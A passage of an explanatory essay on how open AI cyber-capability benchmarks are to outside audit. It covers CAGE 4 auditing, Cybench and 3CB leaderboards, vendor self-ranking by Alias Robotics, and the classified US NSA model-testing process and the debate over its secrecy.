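A paper on a defender called HC-MARL shows why outside challenge matters. It reports scores of −131.6 and −146.2 for two versions of its system, and lists H-MARL at −181.62, which is the score of a weaker variant called H-MARL Meta. Another variant, H-MARL Expert, has a published score of −129.53, which is better than both HC-MARL scores, although its lead over the closer one could be chance. HC-MARL also used seven defending agents, while the official scenario has five.

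Another paper reports that 71% of recovery actions by a defender called ACDZero were correct, compared with 61% for KEEP, but it doesn't define "correct". The auditors scored the same set of KEEP's Restores under two definitions. KEEP scored 45.6% when a Restore counted as correct only if the attacker was actually on the machine, and 71.6% when an earlier alert about the machine was enough. Changing the definition therefore moved KEEP's score by 26 points, compared with the 10-point gap between the two defenders in the ACDZero paper.

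### What the audit needed, and what happened next

The auditors found the discarded commands by reading the simulator's code and measured their effect by running the released defenders. They also had to write their own recording software, because the official script doesn't save the reward at each step or show which machines the attacker really controls.

Because KEEP's training code is public, the auditors could also retrain the system. They repaired two of the code's faults and trained from scratch three times, for as long as a comment in the code suggests is useful. The results were −190, −219 and −317. Only one run matched the released model, so a good released model is weak evidence that the same recipe will reliably produce another.

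The auditors reported their own mistakes. Their first measure of correct Restores checked each machine after the Restore had cleaned it, so every successful Restore counted as an error. For a month, their software also sent commands to busy agents. They have released their code and traces, so anyone can recalculate the paper's figures without running the simulator.

Flaws in an open benchmark may go unfixed even after outsiders report them. In 2024, CAGE 4's maintainers replied to a report that covered the reward penalty for the Restore action, among other issues. They wrote that they would probably leave the code unchanged, because changing it would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge. They said they would update the documentation instead, but the reward tables still omit the penalty. A 2025 report about penalties for invalid actions had received no reply by October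 2026.

Organisers who keep their tasks private could publish nearly everything on the auditors' checklist without giving away any answers. The checklist for publishing a score covers the exact version of the defender, the number and spread of runs, the scoring criterion, the attacker, and whether action counts refer to commands sent or commands carried out.

### Partly open benchmarks

Two universities publish different information about Cybench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. One is Princeton, whose HAL leaderboard offers downloadable traces for every entry, along with the cost, the number of runs and a chart of results by task. In the July 2025 version, o3-mini led with 25%, two tasks ahead of two models with 20%. Critics can read in the traces how o3-mini obtained its ten flags. But seven of the nine entries had only one run, so the data can't show whether o3-mini would still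 lead after a second. HAL did not have o3-mini's exact price, but readers can correct the price it assumed and see the totals change.

Stanford publishes a complete grid of eight models' results on Cybench's 40 tasks, but no traces. The grid allows the paired comparisons that a leaderboard needs. Its scores include partial credit for subtasks, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 0.257 is not comparable with the 17.5% flag-capture rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model. No model earned any credit on one task. Cybench's solution scripts make it unlikely that the task is broken, but a critic would need the traces to see where the models got stuck.

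Both sets cover older models on a benchmark that has since saturated. They are now more useful for studying evaluation methods than for choosing a model.

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* has an open harness and 15 original challenges, of which 11 are public and four are held out. Outsiders can rerun most of the test, and the organisers can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on the public and held-out challenges.

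Four held-out tasks are too few to make this comparison very informative. Suppose a model solves 9 of the 11 public tasks (82%) and 2 of the 4 private ones (50%). If all 15 were equally hard, chance alone would put at least two of its four failures in the private group about 27% of the time. A larger private set would make the check more sensitive, but outsiders could inspect less of the benchmark.

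Organisers can also release tasks after they stop using them, as organisers of human contests often do. Outsiders can then examine a task closely without affecting the original contest, but any fault they find comes too late for people who have already acted on the scores.

If the tasks must stay private, readers depend more on evaluators to report their own errors, as AISI did with the setup error in Zero Energy. Booz Allen left the original text in place when it revised its Cyber Weapon Index. But evaluators can report only the errors they notice, while an open set such as AgentCyberRange lets other people look for errors the evaluators missed.

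### Vendors that test their own products

An organiser that sells one of the systems it ranks has a reason to choose rules, opponents or results that favour it. For example, Alias Robotics' *Attack & Defense CTF Benchmarks* calls the company's own model, alias1, "Best in Class" and states that it consistently outperforms all other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The page also gives success rates of 54.3% for patching and 28.3% for breaking in. These come from the company's 2025 matches, in which every agent ran Claude Sonnet 4, so they are not evidence about alias1. The two rivals named on the page date from 2024, so beating them would not show how alias1 compares with current models.

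Alias Robotics publishes the rules, which allows some outside criticism. A team earns 13 points for each round in which its service stays available. Over a 15-round match, uninterrupted service earns 15 × 13 = 195 points, almost as much as the 200 for an administrator's flag. A high total may come more from a stable service than from successful attacks, so readers need to see each part of the score separately.

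The ranking itself is harder to check because the attack-and-defense environments are available only to subscribers to the company's paid CAI PRO product. An independent critic would have to subscribe and then request access.

The reply to this criticism is that vendors fund much of the public work, and outsiders would have far less to examine without them. Wiz, Hack The Box, Irregular and Dreadnode all sell security products or services, and between them they have published leaderboards, contest results, tests on real products and the largest study of cheating on Cybench described above. Vendors also publish unflattering results. Alias Robotics' researchers reported that most of their early matches between agents ended in draws, and that the defending model alias2-mini locked itself out during an exercise.

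This is a good reason not to dismiss vendors' research, but it doesn't make their rankings of their own products reliable. Readers can trust such a ranking more if someone with no stake in the result can run the same test, and if the vendor publishes every system's results, including its own product's failures.

### The classified US process

The US government has chosen a much more closed arrangement. In his June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump gave agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

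The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the director also sets the standard. Developers can't opt out of the assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and may not learn the result, because the order requires agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

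The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House nevertheless decided to share the framework only with participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

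The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework and related records on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's letter of October 30, which withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total:

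- the seven-page framework, dated July 31
- a seven-page draft order that discusses legal authority
- 28 records, 46 pages in all, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

Protect Democracy had not asked for the benchmark's tasks or scores, so the refusal concerns the rules for government access and early release. The test remains classified whatever happens in the lawsuit.

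### The case for secrecy and the case against

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. Companies might share less about unreleased models if they expected the details to become public.

Public benchmarks also stop being useful quickly. Constantin quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Secret tasks should stay useful longer, because developers can't train models on them. If the tasks contain unpatched flaws in real products, publishing them would also help attackers. Keeping the threshold secret also prevents developers from tuning a model to score just below it.

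Critics object mainly to the lack of oversight. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get access, without scrutiny from Congress, the public or outside experts. In Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

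Secrecy also keeps companies outside the process from preparing for the requirements. The unknowns that Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions* include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second matters to institutes such as AISI, which need access to US companies' models to test them.

A classified test can also contain mistakes. Experts inside government may find them, but outsiders can't audit the test the way the CAGE 4 auditors did theirs. If a scoring rule counted the wrong thing, a developer might learn only that the NSA had designated its model, and have no way to show that the designation was wrong.

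The arguments for secrecy are strongest for tasks and traces, which contain answers and possibly working attacks. They are weaker for the number of attempts, the token budget, the treatment of refusals and the presence of defenders. AISI published many such details about Zero Energy while keeping the range private. Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide, because doing so would help honest developers plan but also help others avoid it.

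The order allows agencies to share assessments with researchers, so agencies could let experts with security clearance examine the tasks and scoring code and publish a summary of any faults. This would provide some independent checking without releasing the answers, though the government would still choose the experts and decide how much they could report.
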